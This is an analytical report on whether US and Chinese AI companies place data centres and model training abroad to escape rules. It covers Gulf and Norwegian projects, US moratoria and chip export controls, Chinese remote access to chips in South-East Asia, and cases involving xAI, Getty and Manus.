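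| Narvik, Norway | Nscale | Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI | 230 MW, perhaps 520 MW later | Contracts for 100 MW, due in 2027 | Not stated |
| Microsoft's expansion in the UAE | Khazna, part of G42 | Microsoft's cloud business | 200 MW | Due by the end of 2026 | Mostly inference |
| Humain with AMD, Saudi Arabia | Humain and partners | Humain's customers | 250 MW, perhaps 1 GW by 2030 | First systems running | Inference |
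| Humain with Nvidia, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain's customers and an unnamed US client | 84 MW | First 14 MW due by the end of 2026 | Not stated |
| Google in Malaysia | Google | Not stated | Not stated ($15 billion) | Announced in November 2026 | Not stated |

Stargate UAE is the largest project with a leading American AI developer as its main customer. G42, an Emirati AI company, is building it with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. The wider campus could reach 5 GW, but everything beyond the first gigawatt is still only planned, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). In October, El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* described the first 200 MW as almost finished, but The National found it unclear how far the work had progressed.

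The partners mostly describe Stargate UAE as a place to serve users. OpenAI said the data centre could provide compute within a 2,000-mile radius, an area with up to half the world's population, according to Capacity Media's *OpenAI to open first international Stargate data centre in UAE*. Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said it would be able to connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Both statements describe inference, though the same chips can also train models.

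*Inside the UAE's $30 bn AI bet* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Microsoft has spent or committed $15.2 billion in the UAE since 2023, including more than $7.9 billion for 2026 to 2029. When Microsoft and G42 announced their 200 MW expansion in November 2025, Microsoft said it was using its chips in the UAE to give customers access to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

In Saudi Arabia, American firms mostly work with Humain, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025. Humain aims to have 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). So far it has much less. The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reported in August that the first systems with AMD's chips were running. The deployment starts at 25 MW, and AMD's chief executive called it the company's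 largest inference cluster outside the United States, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«هيوماين» و«إيه إم دي» تطوران بنية للذكاء الاصطناعي بـ250 ميغاواط في السعودية* (2026).

Humain also plans up to 84 MW of Nvidia systems. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of this, starting in June 2027, is for an American client that neither company has named. Humain is developing another 100 MW at Oxagon, on the Red Sea, and the cloud company Nebius has provisionally agreed to take half. Nebius expects its first capacity in late 2027, but CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* gives 2028 for the site. The AMD, Nvidia and Oxagon plans total at most 434 MW (250 + 84 + 100). Adding the 500 MW data centre that Humain and xAI announced in November 2025 would bring this to 934 MW, a little over half of what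 Humain wants in 2027.

### How the Norwegian and British plans changed

In July 2025, OpenAI, Nscale and the Norwegian investor Aker announced Stargate Norway, a data centre where they planned to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. OpenAI was to take about half of the site's 230 MW capacity. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent more than 30,000 chips there from 2027, and OpenAI said it would get its Norwegian compute through Microsoft. Techzine's *OpenAI scales back Stargate in Europe; Microsoft fills the gap* (2026) explains that this suited OpenAI financially because it had already promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft cloud services.

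Construction in Narvik has continued. *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik* (Fenstad, 2026) reports contracts for three buildings, with a combined 100 MW, that the builders expect to finish in 2027. Demand is less certain. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that Microsoft turned down an option in November to more than double an Nscale contract, although the summary of that report does not name the site.

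OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026 and blamed the regulatory environment and energy prices. AI developers rarely name regulation as a reason not to build in a foreign country. OpenAI did not say which rules it meant. It had planned to rent the chips from Nscale, so another customer could rent them instead. ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026) cites a report that Google would do so. If it did, British rules and energy prices were not prohibitive for every company.

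### The war with Iran

In March 2026, during the war that had begun the month before, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The company's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has also come under attack.

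Six people familiar with the project told Reuters that UAE officials were revising plans for the 5 GW campus, and four said it would probably become a network of sites across the country (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). Officials are also considering air defences and putting some buildings underground. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The first gigawatt is going ahead at the original site with some extra protection.

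Splitting the campus into separate sites would make it less useful for frontier training, because the chips in a large training run exchange data constantly and work best close together. Inference would be affected less, since separate sites can answer different users. Each site would also need its own grid connection, backup power and cooling, which would raise the cost of both training and inference.

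Data centres in the region are still at risk of attack. In October a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that they could become targets if the fighting resumed. The same month a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people, and Saudi Arabia postponed its main investment conference. Humain still announced its expanded Nvidia order days later.

### How much of the compute is abroad

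The overseas projects are large, but the same companies are building much more at home. In September 2025 OpenAI put the planned capacity of its American Stargate sites at nearly 7 GW. Its overseas plans consisted mainly of 1 GW in the UAE and about half of the 230 MW at Narvik, which is 0.115 GW. The overseas share was therefore

1.115 ÷ (7 + 1.115) ≈ 14 per cent.

This comparison uses planned capacity, and plans can fail both in the United States and abroad. In September 2026 Oracle declared force majeure, a claim that events outside its control prevented it from meeting its obligations, at a New Mexico campus meant for OpenAI. Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks* that environmental opposition and regulatory setbacks had complicated the search for power. If OpenAI's American total fell to 5 GW, the overseas share would rise to 18 per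 cent, provided all the planned overseas projects went ahead.

For Microsoft, only spending figures are available. Its $7.9 billion in the UAE over four years averages about $2 billion a year. In January 2025 it expected to spend around $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year, more than half of it (over $40 billion) in the United States. Its annual UAE spending is therefore less than 5 per cent of its expected US spending, and part of the UAE money pays for running costs rather than construction.

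Anthropic has announced a $50 billion programme of American data centres, starting in Texas and New York, and according to its share prospectus, most of its data centres are in the United States. Google's $15 billion for Malaysia, even if spent all at once, would be about 2 per cent of the $690 billion or more that the industry is spending on AI this year.

### Electricity, money and customers

Electricity is probably the most important reason for choosing these countries. Tom Brown, an Anthropic executive, told G20 countries in September that a shortage of power and construction workers was holding back all of the industry's progress, according to Prokerala's *Build data centres to win AI race* (2026). OpenAI's decisions in Europe fit this explanation. Its chief executive praised Narvik for clean, affordable energy, and the company stopped in Britain partly because energy was expensive.

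The National contrasts the UAE's speed with the United States, where new AI campuses can wait years for power and projects totalling about 2,300 GW are queuing to connect to the grid. Most of that queue consists of power plants and batteries, which would add supply, so the figure exaggerates the competition for power. The two countries do differ in planning, since state-backed companies in the UAE plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together.

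The UAE does not yet have enough spare electricity for the full 5 GW campus. A 1 GW site running at full load all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (1 GW × 8,760 hours), almost three times the 3 terawatt-hours that all the country's data centres used in 2025. The full campus would need about 44 terawatt-hours, a quarter of the country's electricity consumption. The UAE is building a solar and battery project that will supply 1 GW around the clock from 2027, and a 1 GW gas plant for data centres, but together they would cover less than half of the campus's demand. The UAE's rules are also not always looser than American ones. Companies there cannot sign their own contracts to buy renewable power, which is allowed in much of the United States.

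Gulf governments also provide money. G42 is leading the $30 billion first phase of the campus, and the Saudi wealth fund backs Humain. The UAE has also promised to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States, and UA.News names the Abu Dhabi fund MGX among that project's early investors. An AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars has a reason to build where its investors want a data centre, regardless of the local rules. But Humain wants to rely less on the fund and to sign up tenants before it builds.

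US firms also build abroad to sell to local customers. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI and G42 agreed to supply models to ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, for planning production and managing its business. UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI signed agreements with Abu Dhabi investment firms at the same time. OpenAI could serve these customers from Texas, though responses would take longer, so the contracts don't prove that it needed a local site. A government that pays for a data centre is also likely to buy the services it provides, so it is hard to separate the motive of local sales from that of government funding.

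Data-residency rules, which require certain data to stay in a country, can make a local site necessary. Humain and its American partners tell customers they will have more control over where their data is stored, and Amazon plans to open a Saudi cloud region by the end of 2026. A company that builds abroad to comply with such a rule is responding to the host country's law rather than avoiding a law at home, so it is not engaging in arbitrage.

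American diplomacy connects several of these motives. The UAE campus was part of an agreement that President Trump announced on a visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia's chips. OpenAI publicly thanked Trump for making its part of the project possible. Because the American president helped to arrange the site, it is a poor example of a firm escaping American government control.

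### Opposition to data centres in the United States

In 2026 American voters and officials gave companies a new reason to consider building abroad. In mid-July New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, and on 3 August the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, announced a pause until regulators had audited the state's projects, according to The New Republic's *If America Doesn’t Want Data Centers, Where Will They Go?*. New York's moratorium applies to data centres above 20 MW. The Texas pause covered grid approvals for sites of 75 MW or more and, from September, environmental permits.

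BGR's *Why Are So Many US States Trying To Ban Data Centers?* counts 15 states where legislators had tried to impose a statewide moratorium on new data centres by August. Only New York's passed, six failed, and Maine's was vetoed. More than 150 local governments, however, had banned new data centres. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium* cites a September poll by Quinnipiac University in which 85 per cent of Democrats, 76 per cent of independents and 55 per cent of Republicans opposed new data centres in their communities.

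The November elections made further moratoria more likely. The governors-elect of Texas, Ohio and Georgia have all called for them, according to *Data Center Moratorium Threats Cloud Energy Plays* (Scott, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a national freeze on building and upgrading AI data centres until Congress passes a broad AI law. That law would have to include government review of AI products before release, according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), which opposes the bill. A company could escape the freeze by building in Malaysia, but it would still face the review if it sold its products to Americans. To become law, the bill would need either the signature of a president who supports data centres or a two-thirds vote in both houses.

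Estimates of the damage vary in quality. Lacalle (2026) attacks the moratoria in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift* and puts the value of American projects blocked or delayed by local opposition in the first half of 2026 at about $198 billion. That is more than a quarter of this year's spending on AI, but the comparison is misleading because companies spread a project's cost over several years and a delayed project may still go ahead. A Goldman Sachs analysis found that moratoria could delay up to 45 per cent of planned American data centres.

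In *Data center diaspora*, Sunnucks quotes the consultant Stanislav Kazanov as saying that 26 per cent of the 633 GW of planned American capacity is in states whose next governor wants an immediate moratorium. That would be about 165 GW. But 633 GW is not far below the country's peak electricity demand, so developers will never build most of it, with or without a moratorium.

Anthropic has been the most explicit in citing moratoria as a reason to build abroad. In its share prospectus, filed on 26 October 2026, it warned that most of its data centres were in the United States, where changes in regulation, moratoria and power failures could disrupt them. It also said that opposition to data centres had become better organised and that its own public profile might attract attention to its projects. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* reports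 that the company said it was expanding its international network of data centres to reduce these risks.

A prospectus is better evidence than a lobbying letter because investors can sue a company over false statements in it. Anthropic also has a specific reason to worry, since Texas and New York, the first two states in its $50 billion programme, are the two that have since restricted construction statewide. However, many of its sites there were due to open during 2026 and probably already had permits. Companies also list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from such lawsuits. Anthropic's statement shows that moratoria influenced its plans, but not how much it will build abroad or whether it will train models there.

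Google's announcement in Malaysia came the day after the elections, and Sunnucks presents it as part of a turn towards other countries. The election results cannot have prompted the project, because a company needs months to find land and power for one that size. Google may have been responding to the earlier moratoria, but it also has customers in Southeast Asia to serve.

Opinions differ on what US companies will move abroad. Kazanov expects them to try friendlier US states, federal land and sites with their own power plants first. He thinks training is more likely than inference to leave, because no user is waiting for a response while a model trains. That makes sense technically, but the overseas projects whose partners have described a use are mainly for inference. Thomas Anglero, who runs a Norwegian AI company, argues that Anthropic and OpenAI need American data centres to serve Americans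 quickly. Arnold Platz, a Hungarian technology executive, calls the trend "diversification, not an exodus". The New Republic describes Latin America as the most likely destination because it has cheap land, plenty of renewable power and, in Mexico's case, a location close enough to serve American users.

### Chip licences and the AI Diffusion Rule

Federal law restricts how much computing capacity American firms can place abroad. Since October 2023, a company has needed a licence from the Commerce Department to send the most advanced AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia and some other countries. The rule depends on the chip's destination, so it applies even if an American company owns the data centre there.

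In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, his administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have turned these controls into a worldwide system. It divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies, including Norway and the UK, could receive chips with few restrictions. Countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, remained barred from receiving them. All other countries, including the UAE, Saudi Arabia, India and Malaysia, faced limits on how many they could receive.

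A large American cloud company could obtain a general authorisation to build in this last group without a separate licence for each site. In return, it had to keep at least 50 per cent of its AI compute in the United States and at least 75 per cent in the United States and the 18 allies combined. It could place no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside the allied group. A company with 10 GW of compute would have had to keep at least 5 GW at home and could have placed at most 2.5 GW outside the allied group, including at most 0.7 GW in the UAE. The rule also required licences to send the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to most countries.

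Stargate UAE would have exceeded the 7 per cent limit if the rule had counted it as OpenAI's compute. Its one gigawatt is 12 per cent of the roughly 8.1 GW OpenAI planned in 2025, and OpenAI would have needed more than 14 GW in total (1 ÷ 0.07) to stay within the limit. This is only an approximation, because the rule measured processing performance instead of electric power and G42, which is not American, owns the site. The limit would not have applied to Narvik, since Norway was one of the 18 allies.

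The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE nine days later. The change in American regulation therefore helped move computing capacity abroad by relaxing a limit on building there, whereas critics of regulation argue that tighter rules drive firms overseas.

The older licence requirement for American chips still applied to the UAE, although Capacity Media wrote at the time that the country was no longer subject to restrictions on them. The National reported in October 2026 that both Gulf countries still depended on American approval. In 2025 the administration negotiated with one government at a time and decided on licences case by case, rather than replacing the withdrawn rule with a general limit on a company's overseas share.

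In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. About 6,000 similar chips in Humain's Nvidia order need 14 MW, so 35,000 would use about 80 MW, less than half the capacity of the first stage of Stargate UAE. Washington can therefore slow the project by delaying the next licence.

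Congress could restrict exports again. In October 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act as part of a defence bill. The act would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before selling them to countries such as China, but Congress left it out of the final law. Kazanov points out that the new Congress could also pass export controls. Such controls would make it harder to build abroad, just as moratoria make it harder to build at home.

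### Whether any of the projects is regulatory arbitrage

A project counts as arbitrage if the firm escaped a rule by building abroad and would have built at home without that rule. On the available evidence, Stargate UAE meets neither condition. OpenAI and its partners chose Abu Dhabi more than a year before New York and Texas halted construction. The chip rules still apply to equipment in the Gulf, and OpenAI's duties under SB 53 depend on the models it develops and offers in California, not on where its computers are. Slow US grid connections may have contributed to the decision, and an official delay can count as a rule. But nobody has shown that OpenAI would otherwise have built the same gigawatt at home. It was already planning seven times as much capacity there, and a US site would not have given the Emirati investors a local data centre.

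Narvik is an even weaker candidate for regulatory arbitrage, because Norway applies the GDPR, which is stricter than US privacy law. Microsoft's sites in the UAE serve its cloud customers in the region, and much of that business would not have gone to an American data centre. Humain is a Saudi company building its own capacity in Saudi Arabia. The 50 MW for an American client is harder to judge, because the client's identity and reasons are secret. The companies announced it after the Texas pause, so the client might have gone to Saudi Arabia because it could not build in Texas.

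Google's Malaysian investment could also qualify if Google had wanted to put the same capacity in a state with a moratorium, but it has not said so. Anthropic's expansion comes closest to meeting both conditions, because the company named moratoria as a reason and a foreign site would be free of them. But Anthropic described the expansion as a precaution against future restrictions and power failures. It would be a clear case if Anthropic gave up a particular American site because of a moratorium and built the same capacity abroad.

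OpenAI's pause in Britain looks more like withdrawal than arbitrage. The company cited regulation but said nothing about moving the planned capacity to a country with looser rules.

### The security argument over training abroad

The main argument against training frontier models abroad is that someone could steal them. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more. A foreign government controls the roads, power supply and police around a data centre on its territory, and can put pressure on local staff. Critics of the Gulf projects also point to G42's history of links with Chinese companies. G42 has promised to end those links, but outsiders cannot easily check whether it has.

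Inference carries much of the same risk of theft as training, because a computer needs the model's weights to answer users. A site in Abu Dhabi that serves OpenAI's best model must hold a copy of them. Encryption and secure chips make theft harder but not impossible. A training site also holds the training code and unfinished versions of the next model, which could help a rival build its own. An attack or a dispute with the host government could interrupt a training run that the company can't quickly replace, whereas users' requests can go to another site.

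The war has made the danger of interruption more credible. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the war an "economic earthquake" for countries that had sold themselves as safe places for investment. Air defences and underground halls may protect data centre buildings, but they cannot guarantee power or network connections.

Supporters of the projects reply that the Gulf states will build AI data centres anyway, and that the United States is better off if they use American chips, companies and models rather than Chinese ones. The agreement with the UAE gives this argument some support, since the country accepted limits on its ties with China to get the chips. Washington also gains influence, because the chips need replacing every few years and each new order needs a licence. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has urged G20 governments to welcome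 such investment.

The strength of this reply depends on whether China could supply the Gulf. Lacalle, who wants the United States to build faster, writes that access to advanced chips is China's main constraint. If so, China has few to spare for export, and Washington could ask for stricter security in return for US chips. The reply is stronger in the long term, because a country that builds its data centres and trains its engineers around one supplier's technology will find it hard to switch later.

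The United States can keep its allies as customers without letting companies train frontier models in the Gulf. ADNOC and the Emirati government want to use OpenAI's models, and they can do so even if OpenAI trains them in Texas. Training abroad would mainly help if American power shortages or moratoria kept companies from building enough computing capacity at home. Companies would then have to weigh the greater risk of theft and attack abroad against the delay in getting capacity in the United States.

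## Cases in which a rule did move training, equipment or a company

The United States has barred exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Several Chinese companies have responded by training models in South-East Asia, where data centres could legally buy the same chips. This is a much stronger example of regulatory arbitrage than most American projects in the Gulf and Norway, because the American firms escaped few rules by building there.

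### Why Chinese companies could rent chips they could not import

American export controls apply mainly to goods. Until November 2026, they generally restricted sending advanced chips to China or to companies with headquarters there, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). But a Singaporean company could buy the chips, install them in Malaysia and rent time on them to a customer in Beijing. The customer would send data and instructions over a network and get back a trained model. An Nvidia spokesman quoted in The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* said the rules allowed such arrangements "by design".

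Chinese companies found it much harder to buy the chips than to rent them. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, returned all their applications without acting on them.

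Renting computing capacity abroad was sometimes illegal. The Chinese magazine Caijing, in *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升* (2026), lists three ways to break the law: renting controlled capacity without a licence while on an American blacklist, hiding the real customer behind a shell company, and shipping the chips on to China. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) says that, according to BIS, the older rules already restricted some remote access.

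Washington had opportunities to close the gap earlier. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, found that BIS had not used its power to attach conditions on cloud use to chip licences. The AI Diffusion Rule was also meant to close the gap, according to *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report reprinted in The Irish Times. The rule's withdrawal in May 2025 therefore helped Chinese developers too.

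### Which models Chinese companies trained abroad

The evidence is best for Alibaba and ByteDance. Two people with direct knowledge told the Financial Times in November 2025 that both companies were training their latest language models in South-East Asia. They said training abroad had increased steadily since April of that year, when Washington restricted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China. This timing suggests the export controls were the cause. China matches or beats the United States on access to energy, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times as *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*, so cheap power is a less likely reason for leaving. The Carnegie Endowment also concluded that the two companies "seem to have primarily relied" on chips in South-East Asia to train their most advanced models.

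ByteDance planned one of the largest known clusters with Aolani Cloud, a South-East Asian company. The cluster was to have about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia and cost more than $2.5 billion. But ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and also wanted the cluster to serve foreign customers, so it might have put some of this capacity in Malaysia anyway.

The evidence is weaker for Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, alleged that it had used Nvidia's GB300 chips in Thailand, potentially to train its models (Hamit, 2026, *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology*). He published no evidence (Exame, 2026, *Casa Branca acusa chinesa do Kimi K3 de burlar sanções*). The Information reported that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 by combining capacity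 from at least two Chinese cloud providers, but the summary of that report in Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips* doesn't say where the chips were. The providers could have used data centres in China or abroad.

Researchers have also found traces of restricted chips in the models themselves. Before training, software fills a model's weights with random numbers, splitting the work among the chip's cores. The pattern of numbers therefore depends on how many cores the chip has, and some of that pattern survives training. The research group Unemployment Labs looked for these patterns in models whose weights anyone can download. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports that the group found signs of Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200 and GB300, in six models from DeepSeek,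 Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

This is good evidence that Chinese companies used Blackwell chips, which Nvidia may not export to China. But as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* notes, it doesn't show where the chips were. The companies could have rented them abroad or used smuggled chips in China, as DeepSeek may have done. The Financial Times' sources said in 2025 that DeepSeek trained in China, and The Information later reported that it was using thousands of Blackwell chips smuggled out of South-East Asian data centres. Smuggling breaks the export rule instead of legally avoiding it, and the training stays in China.

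Chinese companies could not move all of their training. China doesn't let its technology companies take private data out of the country, so they have to customise models at home when the work uses a Chinese client's private data. Many also keep inference, which less powerful chips can handle, in China. According to Caijing, people in the industry call this combination "train abroad, run at home".

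### How much of China's compute is abroad

ChinaTalk estimates that remote access provided about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the share at about 24 per cent by the end of the year and expected it to reach 31 per cent by the end of 2027. Three quarters of the foreign data centres in the institute's estimate were in South-East Asia, according to iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026). These figures are uncertain because data centre owners rarely name their customers. ChinaTalk's April estimate was more than a third.

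The share is larger for frontier training, which needs many advanced chips in one place. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips make up about a third of the compute China could use for such training, equivalent to 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic was using roughly that much compute at the end of 2025.

Most of the known capacity is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Three sites there account for about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that the research group Epoch AI has tracked at sites linked to Chinese tenants. Caijing reports that customers had contracted for less than 400 MW in Johor at the end of 2023 and more than 2.3 GW by the summer of 2026. A different rule had already helped Johor's industry grow, because Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 over their use of power and land. Developers built in Johor instead until Singapore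 resumed limited approvals in 2022.

### The American rule of November 2026

A BIS rule meant to close the gap took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that it gives a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. ChinaTalk equates this limit to about 760 H100 chips. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have nearly 50 times as many chips, each more powerful than an H100.

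The rule depends on where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a Chinese developer can't escape it by moving a training run from Malaysia to Norway. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the rule also covers access through intermediaries and chips that are already in use. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers on this scale must get a licence by 17 February 2027 to continue. Separately, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American and the supplier reports the shipments.

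Because of the rule, banks are reconsidering loans for the chips that Aolani was to provide to ByteDance. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, expects the rule to affect the training schedule for his company's next models. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations who said that losing all overseas compute could stretch the time between major releases from six months to more than a year. VOA also reports that Zhipu, another Chinese developer, has fallen behind with GLM-5.5. Zhipu had planned to release that model in November, so a rule that took effect on the 19th can hardly have caused the whole delay.

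American officials are also targeting companies they suspect of moving chips into China. On 24 November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation for doing so, and six related entities, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. Megaspeed denies diverting chips. DayOne, which owns two of the three large Johor sites, is ending its contracts with a Megaspeed unit that rented 18 MW, according to The Straits Times' *DayOne cuts ties with Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*.

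How much training the rule will stop depends heavily on enforcement. ChinaTalk estimates that, by the end of 2028, each additional 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule blocks would delay China's frontier compute by a little over a month. ChinaTalk identifies two main weaknesses. First, the rule exempts compute used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose which videos to show, and BIS may struggle to check what a rented chip is doing. Second, intermediaries could hide their Chinese customers. Some Chinese companies are already looking at data centres in the United States and Europe through local firms with no obvious ties to China.

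Congress has not yet given BIS explicit power over remote access. In January 2026, the House voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would grant that power. The bill was still pending in the Senate in mid-November, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026).

Training may also return to China. DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, according to people familiar with the matter. If this works, other developers may follow, but Huawei plans to make only about 750,000 of its latest chip this year, far fewer than Chinese companies want.

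Alibaba's and ByteDance's training in South-East Asia is the clearest case of regulatory arbitrage in AI. The two companies avoided a restriction on chips and probably would have trained in China without it. But the restriction was American, so the case is not evidence that a country's own AI safety or privacy law drives its developers abroad.

### xAI's gas turbines on the Tennessee border

xAI opened its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The local grid could not supply enough electricity at first, so xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the project, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs. None had an air pollution permit. xAI relied on an exemption for temporary equipment that stays in one place for less than a year, but the centre argued that the exemption did not cover turbines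 like these. In July 2025 the county health department granted xAI a permit for 15 turbines.

xAI put the turbines for its second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where an affiliate had bought the site of a former power plant. Mississippi's environmental regulator let temporary turbines run there for up to a year without a permit, and by early 2026 the site had 27. In February the civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue, arguing that the turbines needed permits under federal law. In March Mississippi's permit board approved 41 permanent turbines for the site. By then xAI had permits in both states, but the March decision did not settle whether it had broken the law by running turbines before it had a permit.

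The move to Mississippi is only a partial case of arbitrage. It put xAI's new turbines outside the Memphis health department's jurisdiction, but the federal Clean Air Act applies in both states. xAI may have chosen Mississippi because officials there interpreted the Act more leniently and organised opposition was weaker. The old power plant was also a convenient site, and xAI might have chosen it even if Memphis had granted every permit quickly.

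xAI kept its computers in Tennessee. The dispute over air permits did not stop it from training at Colossus 2, which The Wall Street Journal describes as the largest data centre in the United States. In January 2026 xAI also announced a data centre in Southaven, Mississippi. The state had offered tax incentives, and xAI kept both Memphis sites, so the new site does not clearly show that xAI was moving its computing out of Tennessee to follow the turbines.

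### Getty's lawsuit and the choice of a training site

A British case shows that the location of training can matter in copyright law. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, a London company, in 2023 for copying millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. British copyright law covers copying done in the UK. Getty dropped its claim over training during the trial in June 2025 because it could not show that any training had taken place in the country. The evidence indicated that the training was done on Amazon's cloud computers in the United States.

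Getty then argued that Stability had brought an infringing copy into the country by offering the model to British users. The High Court in London rejected this in November 2025 because the model's weights do not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a limited trademark claim over early versions that generated images with its watermarks, and later got permission to appeal the copyright ruling. If the ruling stands, a firm can train a model abroad and offer it in the UK, even if the same training in the UK would have infringed copyright. To offer the model in the EU, the firm would need the copyright policy that the AI Act requires.

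The case does not show that Stability chose American computers to avoid British copyright law. Amazon had suitable chips in the United States, and many companies without a copyright problem rented them. Training there also did not protect Stability from Getty, which sued in American courts as well.

A firm looking for more permissive copyright law could go to Japan or Singapore. Since 2019, Japan has allowed companies to copy works for data analysis, including for commercial purposes, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy the works' content and the copying doesn't unreasonably harm the owners' interests. Singapore introduced an exception for computational data analysis in 2021. It also covers commercial use, and a contract can't override it, but the company must have lawful access to the works. Neither country gives rightsholders the general opt-out that they have in the EU.

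No leading developer is publicly known to have chosen a training site because of either exception. A company would have good reason to hide such a motive, because authors suing it elsewhere could use the admission. But developers' choice of sites suggests that copyright was not decisive. American companies have continued to train at home, where they rely on fair use, which courts apply case by case. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books it had downloaded, and it went on planning data centres in Texas and New York. Chinese companies rent most of their known South-East Asian capacity in Johor, although Malaysia has no exception as broad as Singapore's.

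Training in Japan or Singapore would also cost more, because electricity is expensive in both countries and land is scarce in Singapore. The legal benefit is limited, because a company may need to download and store works in other countries before training begins.

### Manus and its move to Singapore

Manus is an AI agent that can carry out tasks such as research and building websites on its own. The Chinese start-up Butterfly Effect launched it in March 2025, and the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment soon afterwards. The US Treasury asked whether the deal fell under restrictions that, since January 2025, have barred Americans from some investments in Chinese AI companies and required them to report others. Manus also depended partly on Claude models, which Anthropic does not offer in China.

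In mid-2025 the company moved its headquarters to Singapore, transferred its core engineers and laid off most of its staff in China. Meta agreed in December to buy it for more than $2 billion. The deal would have faced far more resistance in Washington if the company had still been based in Beijing.

Moving to Singapore had made Manus easier to sell under American rules, but China still claimed authority over the company, which had developed its product in China. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry began examining whether the sale complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. In April the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning agency, prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

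There is good evidence that Manus moved to Singapore, but its reasons were probably mixed. It could reach American investors, American models and foreign customers more easily from there. Some of these advantages depended on American restrictions, so regulatory arbitrage is plausibly part of the explanation.

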